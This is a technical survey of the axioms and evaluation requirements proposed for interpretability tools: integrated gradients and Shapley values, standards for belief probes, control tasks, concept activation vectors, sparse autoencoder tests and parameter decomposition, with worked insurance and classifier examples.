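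Integrated gradients can have an advantage over Shapley values when inputs are continuous. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) consider the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with both inputs equal to 2 and a baseline of 0. The Shapley value divides the output equally between the inputs. Integrated gradients gives 100/101 of it to x₁, in proportion to the number of times each input appears in the product, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find this division more equitable. Integrated gradients also takes less computation. It needs 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, while an exact Shapley calculation needs the function's value for all 2ⁿ subsets of the n inputs.

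### Corrections to the uniqueness claim

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods, which accumulate gradients along some path from baseline to input, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and efficiency. They also claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can also satisfy all of these axioms. Later work found errors in both uniqueness claims.

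Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, traced the problem with the claim about path methods to a theorem from economics. The theorem covers only costs that never fall as demand rises, and cost shares that are never negative. A neural network's output can fall as an input rises, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, and the theorem does not apply.

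For example, suppose the function is ab, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). The path raises a to 1, raises b to 1, lowers a to 0, lowers b to 0, then raises a to 1 and finally b to 1. Along this path, a gets −1 and b gets 2. These attributions add up to 1, the change in output, and the method also satisfies dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. But a's attribution is negative even though raising a never lowers the output. The original claim covered only paths on which no input reverses direction, and no average of such paths can give this result.

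Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as inputs move from the baseline towards their actual values. For functions with continuous gradients, the methods that satisfy efficiency, linearity, dummy and this axiom are exactly those that average attributions computed along paths on which no input reverses direction.

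The claim about symmetry failed because the axiom applies only when the two inputs have equal values and equal baselines. Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas pointed out in 2021 that a method can follow the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others, and still satisfy the axiom.

Integrated gradients may also be undefined. The complaint classifier's score is the larger of units 1 and 2, which are always equal. If someone attributes the score to these units, the maximum has no gradient anywhere on the straight line from (0, 0) to (0.9, 0.9), because the two units are equal at every point on it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the same function as an example. The specification for a tool that uses integrated gradients should include what the tool reports in such cases.

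### Affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity

Sundararajan and Najmi take further axioms from the cost-sharing literature. Affine scale invariance requires that attributions not depend on an input's units or zero point. For example, if one of a model's inputs is temperature, converting the input, the baseline and the model from Fahrenheit to Celsius must leave the attributions unchanged.

Affine scale invariance also closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. If every input differs from its baseline, one can rescale them all to go from 0 to 1. The path must then have the same shape as the path from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1), where symmetry applies because all inputs share the same start and end values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that integrated gradients is the only method that follows a single path without turning back and satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

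Demand monotonicity requires that if a function never decreases as input i rises, raising i must not lower its attribution. Integrated gradients violates this axiom. Let the output be the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with a baseline of 0 for both inputs and x₂ = 3. At x₁ = 1, integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁. At x₁ = 4, the output is 3, but integrated gradients attributes all of it to x₂, which is now the smaller input, so the attribution of x₁ falls to 0. The Shapley value of x₁ rises from 0.5 to 1.5 over the same change.

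Integrated gradients satisfies a different axiom, proportionality. If the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, attributions must be proportional to the inputs. For (x₁ + x₂)³ with inputs of 5 and 1, integrated gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. Proportionality makes sense if the inputs are interchangeable, such as money from two investors in the same fund. Demand monotonicity matters more if a reader will compare two people's attributions and expect that, other things being equal, the person with the larger input has at least as large an attribution.

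Sundararajan and Najmi claimed that the Shapley value computed from a baseline is the only attribution method that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity. They also claimed that integrated gradients is the only such method if proportionality replaces demand monotonicity. Both results depend on reducing attribution to cost sharing. Lundstrom and colleagues found a gap in that step and showed that the result for integrated gradients is false as stated. Adding non-decreasing positivity as an axiom repairs the result. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any one attribution method is best for every purpose, and suggest using the less common axioms to decide where integrated gradients is appropriate.

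### Why there are many Shapley values

Shapley's uniqueness theorem takes the value function v as given. In economics v is often a fact, such as the cost of serving a group of customers. For a model, someone has to choose v by deciding what replaces a missing input, just as with ablation. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) points out that the axioms govern only how to combine the values v(S) into attributions. No way of combining them can correct a badly chosen v.

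The next table applies the Shapley formula to the same customer and the same insurance model, and changes only v.

| What the customer is compared with | a (under 25) | b (powerful car) | c (red car) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An older driver without a powerful car | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| An older driver with a powerful car | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A young driver without a powerful car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
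| A pool of customers, half with all inputs 1 and half with all inputs 0, each used as a baseline in turn | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.5 |
| The same pool, with v(S) as the average surcharge of customers who match on S | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Integrated gradients gives the same results as the Shapley value for the three single baselines. When the comparison is an older driver with a powerful car, only age can explain the difference, so a gets all £300. When it is a young driver without a powerful car, b gets all of the £100 difference. Sarpong and Commey use a similar example, the product of two inputs, and conclude that both answers are valid because they answer different comparison questions.

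The reader's purpose can often determine the baseline. The refused loan applicant needs only factors that can change, so Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything else. Similarly, the useful comparison for a customer who wants to pay less is a young driver with a less powerful car. Choosing a baseline for images is harder. Many users of integrated gradients choose a black image, but black pixels then always get zero attribution because they match the baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues note that this is a problem for a model that has to recognize a blackbird. One remedy is to average over a black and a white baseline, and another is to use training images as baselines.

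In the last row of the table, the unused input c gets £50 because in this pool you can infer the driver's age and the type of car from the car being red. The dummy axiom still holds for v, because v changes when c becomes available, but it no longer guarantees that an input the model doesn't use gets zero. A specification should therefore state whether its axioms apply to v or to the model. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that people naturally read them as statements about the model.

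Methods that cite the same theorem can disagree because they can use different v. Gevaert and Saeys (2024) show in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* that three choices define a large class of attribution methods: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove inputs, and how to combine the results. They list 15 methods that combine results in Shapley's way but differ in which behaviour they explain and how they remove inputs. Some explain a single output, for example, while others explain the model's error over a whole dataset. A requirement that a tool "report Shapley values" therefore leaves the first two choices open.

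### Whether importance has to add up

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, question the axioms. They study how much an input matters for prediction across a population rather than for one output, but most of their criticism applies to both. They object to the efficiency axiom (not the one called additivity) because they see no reason to expect importance to be additive, especially when inputs interact. They also ask why an input's importance should depend on every possible subset of inputs, when most subsets make poor models. They find Shapley values hard to interpret as well. If one input's value is ten times another's, it is unclear in what sense that input is ten times as important.

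In the insurance model, the Shapley value for the powerful car is £50, but a young driver who switches to a less powerful car saves £100. The value for age is £250, but being under 25 adds either £200 or £300, depending on the car. Neither attribution matches the effect of any single change. Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer a measure with a direct meaning, the increase in a model's prediction error without the input. For a single output, the corresponding measure is the drop when one input returns to its baseline, which is £300 for age and £100 for the car. These add up to £400, more than the total surcharge of £300, because both drops include the £100 charged only to young drivers of powerful cars.

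They propose their own axioms. Under one, an input has zero importance if and only if the prediction function does not depend on it. The dummy axiom only requires that an input the model ignores get a value of zero, so a Shapley value of zero does not show that the model ignores the input. For the function 2ab − a, with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, changing a from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1 when b is 0 and raises it by 1 when b is 1. These effects average to a Shapley value of 0, even though the function depends on a. An auditor who has to confirm that a model makes no use of an applicant's sex would need the two-way axiom. Under another of their axioms, which they concede is debatable, an input's importance in a linear model must equal the square of its coefficient.

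Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, share the worry about efficiency but think Verdinelli and Wasserman's axioms also build in one view of importance. They propose a single minimal axiom, that an input has zero importance exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other inputs provide. The axiom concerns prediction in a population and leaves open how to score the inputs that do add information.

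Sundararajan and Najmi defend efficiency as part of the framing of the attribution problem, which is to divide the whole difference between two outputs among the inputs. According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, efficiency also gives each attribution a meaning, since its size and sign show how much of the change the input accounts for and in which direction. Sundararajan and colleagues consider efficiency clearly desirable when people use the model's score as a number, as with an insurance premium, and not just to pick the most likely label.

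Il Idrissi and colleagues defend only the efficiency axiom. They think Shapley's other axioms give little reason to prefer his formula for explaining models. They recommend first choosing the quantity to explain, then the value function, and then a way to divide the total. They describe one family of rules that keeps efficiency but lets the user weight some orders of arrival more heavily than others. In the insurance example, these rules can attribute anything from £200 to £300 to age and the rest to the car. An insurer who thinks of the driver's age as coming before the choice of car could always put age first, which attributes £200 to age and £100 to the car.

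The case for additivity depends more on the model. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that attributions force a linear description onto a function, so they should at least preserve any linear structure the function already has. This matters for a forest of decision trees, but less for a model that wasn't built by adding other models together. Additivity also causes a problem when a model has several outputs. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) concludes that Shapley's axioms, extended unchanged to such models, rule out explaining the outputs jointly. It suggests relaxing additivity or using a weaker form of efficiency as possible solutions.

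Efficiency is therefore a reasonable requirement for some reports and a harmful one for others. The amounts in a letter that itemizes the £300 surcharge need to add up to £300, and its readers must accept that the division of the last £100 is a convention. An adviser who tells the customer what a different car would save should report £100, and that figure doesn't need to sum with others to a total.

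## Requirements proposed for concept probes and dictionary learning

Most requirements for probes and dictionaries set conditions that a direction or a latent must meet before anyone says that it represents a concept. These conditions are needed because the network may not contain the concept at all. Attribution methods start from a fixed list of inputs, so their axioms only have to govern the scores assigned to those inputs.

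### Why high accuracy is not enough

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. These networks reliably contain a detector for dog heads, and the layers just before it contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A linear probe on one of those earlier layers can combine the outputs of these detectors to predict very accurately whether a picture shows a dog's head, although the network has not yet computed this.

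Suppose the earlier layer has a snout unit s and a fur unit u, each 0 or 1, and only dog heads activate both. A probe that answers "dog head" when s + u > 1.5 is always correct, but the probe does the combining. The concept is therefore accessible at this layer (level 2 of the six levels of claim), but the probe has not identified a direction that the network itself uses for dog heads (level 3). Removing the probe's direction from this layer to make the network forget dogs would also damage its detection of cats, which have fur, and of pigs, which have snouts.

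Olah argues more broadly that a researcher who starts from a plausible hypothesis will usually find evidence for it, because a network performs many computations that correlate with any concept. Olah concludes that research should work upwards from small parts of the network. Another response is to keep using the probe but set stricter requirements for it.

### Four standards for belief representations

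Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) take this second approach in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They propose four standards for judging whether a probe has found a language model's beliefs. Knowing this would help to detect a model that writes something it internally marks as false. They look for an internal representation of truth, meaning that the model tags a sentence as true or false and uses the tag to work out what to write. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. The examples in the table are partly theirs.

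| Standard | What it requires | A probe that passes | A probe that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers on settled facts that the model should know | Returns "true" for "Paris is the capital of France" and "false" for "Penguins can fly", and is right about most such sentences | Returns "true" for any sentence that names a famous city |
| Coherence | Consistent answers across rephrasings and logical combinations | Gives 0.9 to "The cup is to the right of the dog" and to "The dog is to the left of the cup", and 0.1 to the negation | Gives 0.9 to a sentence and 0.9 to its negation |
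| Uniformity | The same way of decoding in every subject area | Uses one direction, learned from sentences about cities, that also separates true from false sentences about plants | Works for cities, but gets plants backwards |
| Use | The model relies on the representation as it would on a belief | Finds a direction along which marking "Umbrellas keep people dry" as false makes the model recommend a newspaper in the rain | Finds a direction along which the same edit changes nothing the model writes |

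Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain why language models perform well. But researchers can measure accuracy only on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone, on sentences without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

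Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. But many things besides belief are coherent. A probe that tracked what is true in the world of a novel could satisfy every law of probability. Collin Burns and colleagues trained a probe mainly for coherence, and Herrmann and Levinstein found that its answers also broke down on negated statements.

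Uniformity would make a probe useful on questions whose answers nobody knows. The evidence so far is somewhat against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found cases where the direction that separates true from false differs between plain statements about cities and negated ones. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a pragmatic standard. A more elaborate probe could meet it if researchers learned to predict where a model stores each type of belief.

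Use is the only one of the four requirements that concerns what the network does with the information, and it is the hardest to test. For grammar, the expected effect of an edit is clear. If a researcher changes the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should follow it with "is" instead of "are". But the effect of a belief also depends on the model's goals. More accurate beliefs help an honest model tell the truth and help a deceptive model deceive, so a researcher who doesn't know the model's goal can't always tell which change in behaviour would pass the test.

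Every value function has Shapley values, but a language model may have no representation that meets all four of these standards, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that possibility. In that case, the tool should report that it found no belief. A tool that always returns its best-scoring direction can't do this, so a specification based on these standards needs to set a threshold for each one and state what the tool outputs when no direction reaches all four thresholds.

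### What the probe itself could have learned

If a layer's activations preserve everything about a sentence, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can learn in this way. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they draw a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and keep it fixed in every sentence, so "cat" might always be a verb. Knowledge of grammar is no help here. The probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. They then define

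selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In a control task, each word must keep the same random label every time it occurs. If each occurrence got a new label, no probe could beat chance on unseen sentences, so a probe that memorizes would look as selective as one that doesn't. Barez and colleagues leave out this condition and describe a control task simply as random labels for inputs.

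The next table gives results in per cent for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Part-of-speech tagging | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the large one can memorize nearly as well as it can tag. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may arise because probes can easily identify individual words there.

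That explanation also exposes a weakness in the measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that uses a prompt in place of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on a control task for tagging, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions whether control accuracy is due to the probe alone. The random tags depend on which word is present, and the activations carry that information, so a high control score may partly reflect the model.

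A control task also has to match the shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an internal state from a written chain of reasoning will recover the answer when researchers copy it into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1, all 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

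Control tasks don't solve Olah's problem. A linear probe for dog heads that reads only a snout unit and a fur unit has far too little capacity to memorize random labels for thousands of pictures, so it would be highly selective even though the layer has no dog-head detector.

### What a concept vector stands for

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction that separates a layer's activations on examples of a concept from its activations on other inputs. Researchers use it to find out whether the concept raises the score for a class, such as whether stripes raise the score for "tiger". For each picture x in the class, they compute

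S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

where a stands for the layer's activations on x, h gives the class score from those activations, and v is the CAV. S(x) is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move along v. The TCAV score is the share of pictures for which S(x) is positive.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) finds evidence against three assumptions that would make these scores easy to interpret: that a concept's vectors in different layers have the same effect, that a vector represents only the concept in its label, and that the vector does not depend on where in the picture the concept appears.

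Two vectors are consistent across layers only if adding one in the earlier layer has exactly the same effect as adding the other in the later layer, for every picture. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires the computation between the layers to be linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly along the first vector. Real networks are unlikely to meet that condition. In their experiments, neighbouring layers sometimes gave opposite results about whether a concept raised or lowered a class score. They rate agreement from 0, when the layers split evenly, to 1, when all give the same result. The average was 0.841 on their synthetic pictures and 0.868 on ImageNet, but 23% and 14% of the ratings, respectively, were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite result from the rest. Requiring the same report for every layer would therefore be unrealistic, so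 the report should name the layer instead.

One experiment tested whether a vector represents only its label, using networks trained on pictures of coloured, textured shapes. In one version of the dataset, triangles were the only red shapes. The class "striped triangle" depended only on stripes and shape, yet its TCAV score for red was high because the vectors for red and triangle pointed in similar directions. The network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it probably did not rely on colour, though a slight influence is possible because TCAV scores count even tiny effects. Vectors for concepts that exclude each other tended to point in opposing directions, so the vector for red also represented "not blue" and "not green".

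The examples used to build the vector also affect its meaning, as the baseline does for an attribution. If every example has stripes on the left, the vector represents stripes on the left. In a test on skin lesions, vectors for medical concepts separated examples from random pictures with only 50–65% accuracy, which rose to 60–75% when the comparison pictures were ones experts had labelled as lacking the concept. Nicolson and colleagues recommend building vectors for several layers, checking that related concepts have the expected similarities, and plotting which parts of the picture contribute. A requirement for a CAV tool should also specify the comparison set.

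### Canonical units, stitching and meta-SAEs

A dictionary also needs requirements for its list of latents as a whole. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is:

- unique, with no alternative versions;
- complete, with every necessary unit included;
- atomic, with no unit that divides into smaller ones.

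Researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find such a set. Leask and colleagues test this on eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They also compare two SAEs of different sizes trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

SAE stitching tests completeness by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked and is called novel. If adding it raises the error, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. This kind is called a reconstruction latent, and it replaces its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of being added alongside them.

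Testing every combination would take too long, so they sort latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In the GPT-2 SAEs, a latent counts as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel compared with the smallest. Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest match in the smallest SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3.

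This shows that the smaller SAEs are incomplete. It doesn't rule out a complete SAE, and Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the largest ones. Their evidence on uniqueness is more limited. When they compared SAEs of the same size, only 6% of latents lacked a close match in the other SAE.

A meta-SAE can test whether latents are atomic. It is an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE's latents, and it rewrites each direction as a sum of a few meta-latents. A meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents, applied to an SAE with 49,152 latents, used an average of four meta-latents per latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To check such breakdowns, a language model used the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents to pick the latent from five descriptions.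 It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing.

The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance in the latents' directions. The breakdowns therefore capture real shared structure but leave a large part of the average latent unexplained. "Einstein" may contain "scientist" and "Germany" without equaling their sum. The meta-latents come from the same kind of training as the original latents, so they may not be atomic either.

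Larger SAEs learn features that smaller ones miss, but they also learn more combinations, such as "blue square", because combining features lowers the sparsity penalty, as it did with the merged latent for past tense and food. This can happen even when colour and shape vary independently. Increasing an SAE's size therefore improves completeness but reduces atomicity. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

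### Three tests against a supervised dictionary

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) replace the search for canonical units with a comparison on one task. GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research found that the model relies on three attributes of the sentence: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which name comes first. They use these attributes to build a supervised dictionary. The direction for "the single name is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. They then test SAEs in three ways, using the supervised dictionary as a reference for good performance.

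**Sufficiency and necessity.** Let a be the original activations, â the dictionary's reconstruction and ā the average activations. Let d(·) be the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", measured as a difference in log-probabilities, when it continues from the activations in brackets. With E for the average over sentences, the two scores are

sufficiency = E[d(â)] / E[d(a)]

necessity = 1 − |E[d(ā + a − â) − d(ā)]| / |E[d(a) − d(ā)]|

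Sufficiency and necessity each have a best value of 1. Sufficiency is high if the model can still do the task with only the reconstruction. To measure necessity, the researcher removes the reconstruction and leaves the average plus whatever the dictionary missed. If the dictionary missed nothing relevant, the model should do no better than with the average alone.

Measuring necessity can reveal that a dictionary has missed a backup unit. Suppose a dictionary for the complaint classifier reconstructs unit 1 perfectly but always gives unit 2 its average value of 0.3. On the soup sentence, where both units are 0.9, the reconstruction gives 0.9 and 0.3. The score is the larger of the two, so it stays at 0.9, and sufficiency is 1. Subtracting the reconstruction and adding the averages gives 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.3 for unit 1 and 0.9 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9 for unit 2. The score is still 0.9, while the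 averages alone would give 0.3, so necessity is 1 − 0.6/0.6 = 0.

The editing test checks whether a researcher can change one attribute of a sentence by changing a few latents. To change the name Mary to Alice, for example, an algorithm is allowed to remove latents that are active on the original sentence and add latents that are active on the same sentence with Alice in it. In the main experiment, it can change only two latents in total. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same next word as it does with the real activations from the Alice sentence. Makelov and colleagues also measure how much of the reconstruction the edit removes, because a dictionary with a separate latent for every combination of names and order (about 100,000 latents) could otherwise pass by replacing the whole reconstruction.

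The algorithm may choose different latents for each sentence, and they need not have a meaning a person can name. This is deliberate, because a dictionary can be useful for control even if it divides the task differently than the three attributes do.

**Interpretation consistent with causal role.** Each latent gets a label, such as "the single name is Mary". Precision is the share of sentences activating the latent for which the label is true, and recall is the share of sentences with a true label that activate the latent. Makelov and colleagues combine them as

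F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A high F1 shows only that the label and the latent are correlated. The researcher then repeats the editing test, but must choose latents by their labels. If removing the latents labelled "Mary" doesn't change the model's answer, the labels do not describe what the latents do.

The supervised dictionary did well on all three tests. Standard SAEs trained on sentences from this task reconstructed the activations well but were much worse for editing. Two newer designs, gated and top-k SAEs, did nearly as well as the supervised dictionary, particularly when the algorithm could ignore the labels. SAEs trained on general web text did worse. In an earlier version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) found that edits with these SAEs often needed 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect.

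That version also describes a failure that reconstruction error would not reveal. At one place in the model, both names affect the output about equally, but the activations for the single name are slightly larger. The SAEs learned latents for many single names and hardly any for repeated names. When the researchers weakened the activations for single names, more latents for repeated names appeared. A small difference in activation size can therefore determine which concepts a dictionary includes.

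The main limitation is that someone has to know the relevant attributes beforehand. Makelov and colleagues could rely on a detailed earlier analysis of this task, but few tasks have one. Their tests can show that a dictionary works well for a known purpose, but not that it is the right dictionary for the whole model.

### Requirements on the weights

Probes and SAEs analyze activations, which a network computes using its parameters, mostly weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) argues that a decomposition should therefore divide the network's parameters into parts. An SAE's latents don't show an engineer which weights to edit, and they make it hard to predict how the network will behave on a different kind of data. In the complaint classifier, a method that works from the weights and checks their effect on the output could show that the weights into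 unit 3, the past-tense unit, are never needed.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all the network's parameters as one long list of numbers θ and splits it into components P₁, …, P_C, each a list of the same length. They set three requirements:

- Faithful: the components add up to the original parameters, so θ = P₁ + … + P_C.
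- Minimal: on any input, as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- Simple: each component uses as little computational machinery as possible.

They measure simplicity by adding up the ranks of all the weight matrices in the active components. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions it acts on. "Faithful" is stricter here than for circuits, because two networks can behave identically but have different weights.

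All three requirements are necessary. A single component that contains the whole network is faithful and minimal, but not simple. A separate component for each weight is faithful and simple, but not minimal, because a typical input would need a huge number of them. A smaller network that imitates the original could be minimal and simple without being faithful.

During training, the method estimates how much each component contributes to the output, keeps only those that contribute most, and adjusts them to reproduce the output on their own. Braun and colleagues tried it on three small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One stored more inputs than it had hidden units, another computed more functions than it had units, and the third spread such computations over several layers. In all three, the components matched the known mechanisms with small errors.

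Bushnaq and colleagues add a fourth requirement, mechanistic faithfulness, under which the output must stay the same no matter how many of the unneeded components are restored. Suppose a network has one mechanism, W, for recognizing food, and someone splits it into three components: W for sentences about soup, another W for sentences about bread, and −W. These add up to W, and each sentence needs only one of them, so the split is faithful and minimal. But restoring −W on a sentence about soup cancels the component in use and changes the output. The fourth requirement therefore rejects this split, which duplicates a shared mechanism.

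Checking every combination is impossible for a large network, so their method searches for the combinations that do the most damage and trains the components to withstand them. On a language model with 67 million parameters, the method showed less splitting than the activation-based methods they compared it with. They also used the components to manually edit how the model predicts emotions.

The argument for using weights is open to several objections. Activation-based methods have already taught researchers much about language models, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. 67 million parameters is also tiny by current standards. And parameter decomposition still depends on data, because minimality counts the components needed on a particular set of inputs. Suppose the complaint score did depend on units 3 and 4, and that past tense and food always occurred together in the reviews. One component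 for both would then satisfy minimality better than two, and the total rank would be 2 either way. The requirements would therefore favour merging them, as the SAE's training objective does.

A more basic doubt is whether a network has a correct decomposition to find. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, an interview with Filan, Sharkey, who helped develop the method, says he is undecided. Even a network designed by hand may have other descriptions that are equally accurate but longer or more complicated. On this view, the requirements express a preference for short, simple explanations, and meeting them would not prove that the components are the network's "true" mechanisms. Like the Shapley axioms, this preference still needs a use to justify it.

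### Redundancy, correlation and hierarchy in each list

None of these lists was written to settle the three ambiguous cases, but some have implications for them. For example, coherence limits how a model can treat hierarchy. If every soup is a food, the laws of probability don't allow a model to be more confident that a dish is soup than that it is food. Parameter decomposition addresses only part of the redundancy problem. The backup's weights have to appear somewhere in the sum, but unit 1 is enough for every complaint, so a decomposition can meet all four requirements without counting unit 2 as needed.

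| Tool and list of requirements | Redundancy | Correlation | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: Shapley axioms | Inputs with the same effect in every combination get equal credit | Unsaid; the value function decides whether an unused but correlated input gets credit | Unsaid; the value function may have to cover impossible cases, such as soup that is not food |
| Probes: four belief standards | Unsaid; if the model stores a belief twice, editing one copy may have no effect and a correct probe may fail on use | Accuracy can't separate truth from a property that always accompanies it; new subject areas and edits may | Coherence requires at least as much confidence in the parent as in the child |
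| Probes: control tasks | Unsaid | Cover only the shortcut built into the control, such as word identity or position | Unsaid |
| Probes: checks on CAVs | Unsaid | Compare the vectors of related concepts and treat high scores with caution if they are similar | Similarity can reveal a relation, but not which concept is the parent |
| Dictionaries: canonical units | Unsaid; one latent may cover both redundant units | Unsaid whether two concepts that always occur together are one unit or two | Completeness may call for both parent and child, while atomicity excludes a child that divides into the parent and something else |
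| Dictionaries: tests against a supervised dictionary | Necessity exposes a missing backup if it lies in the part of the network under test | An edit to one attribute must leave the others unchanged | Unsaid; a label may cover one name or a group of names |
| Dictionaries of weights: parameter decomposition | The backup's weights must appear, but need not count as important on any input | Unsaid; minimality favours merging mechanisms that always operate together | Components may not duplicate a shared mechanism; otherwise unsaid |

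## Redundancy: when either of two parts would be enough

An attribution gives each part of a model one number. A reader can't tell from these numbers whether either of two parts would be enough or both are needed. Three small models show this. Each has two inputs, a and b, both equal to 1, with a baseline of 0. The OR model outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, the AND model outputs 1 only if both are, and the third model outputs their average.

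### Two inputs joined by OR or AND

| | OR | AND | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(none), v(a), v(b), v(ab) | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 |
| Drop when one input is missing | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Rise when one input is added to the baseline | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Interaction term | −1 | +1 | 0 |

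A tool that only removes inputs would report that neither input of the OR model matters. A tool that only adds them would report the same about the AND model. With two inputs, the Shapley value is the average of the removal and addition effects, so it comes to 0.5 in all three models and hides the difference between them. The interaction term keeps that difference:

v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none)

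This equals the removal effect minus the addition effect. It is negative when the inputs can replace each other and positive when each needs the other to have an effect. For "cold" and "rude" in the soup sentence, it is −0.9. In the insurance model, it is +1, which is the £100 that only young drivers of powerful cars pay.

With more inputs, the interaction between i and j can depend on which others are present. The Shapley interaction index averages over the possibilities. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the formula, which comes from work by Grabisch and Roubens in 1999:

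I_ij = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out both i and j. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) describes an index of zero as no interaction "on average". Positive and negative interactions can cancel. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1. Without c, the output is 1 only when both a and b are present, so their interaction is +1. With c, either is enough, so their interaction is −1. The index averages these to 0, and each input's Shapley value is 1/3. A model that averages its three inputs has the same indices and Shapley values. Only a term for all three inputs together separates the two models (−2 for the first, 0 for the second), and a full set of such terms for n inputs contains 2ⁿ numbers.

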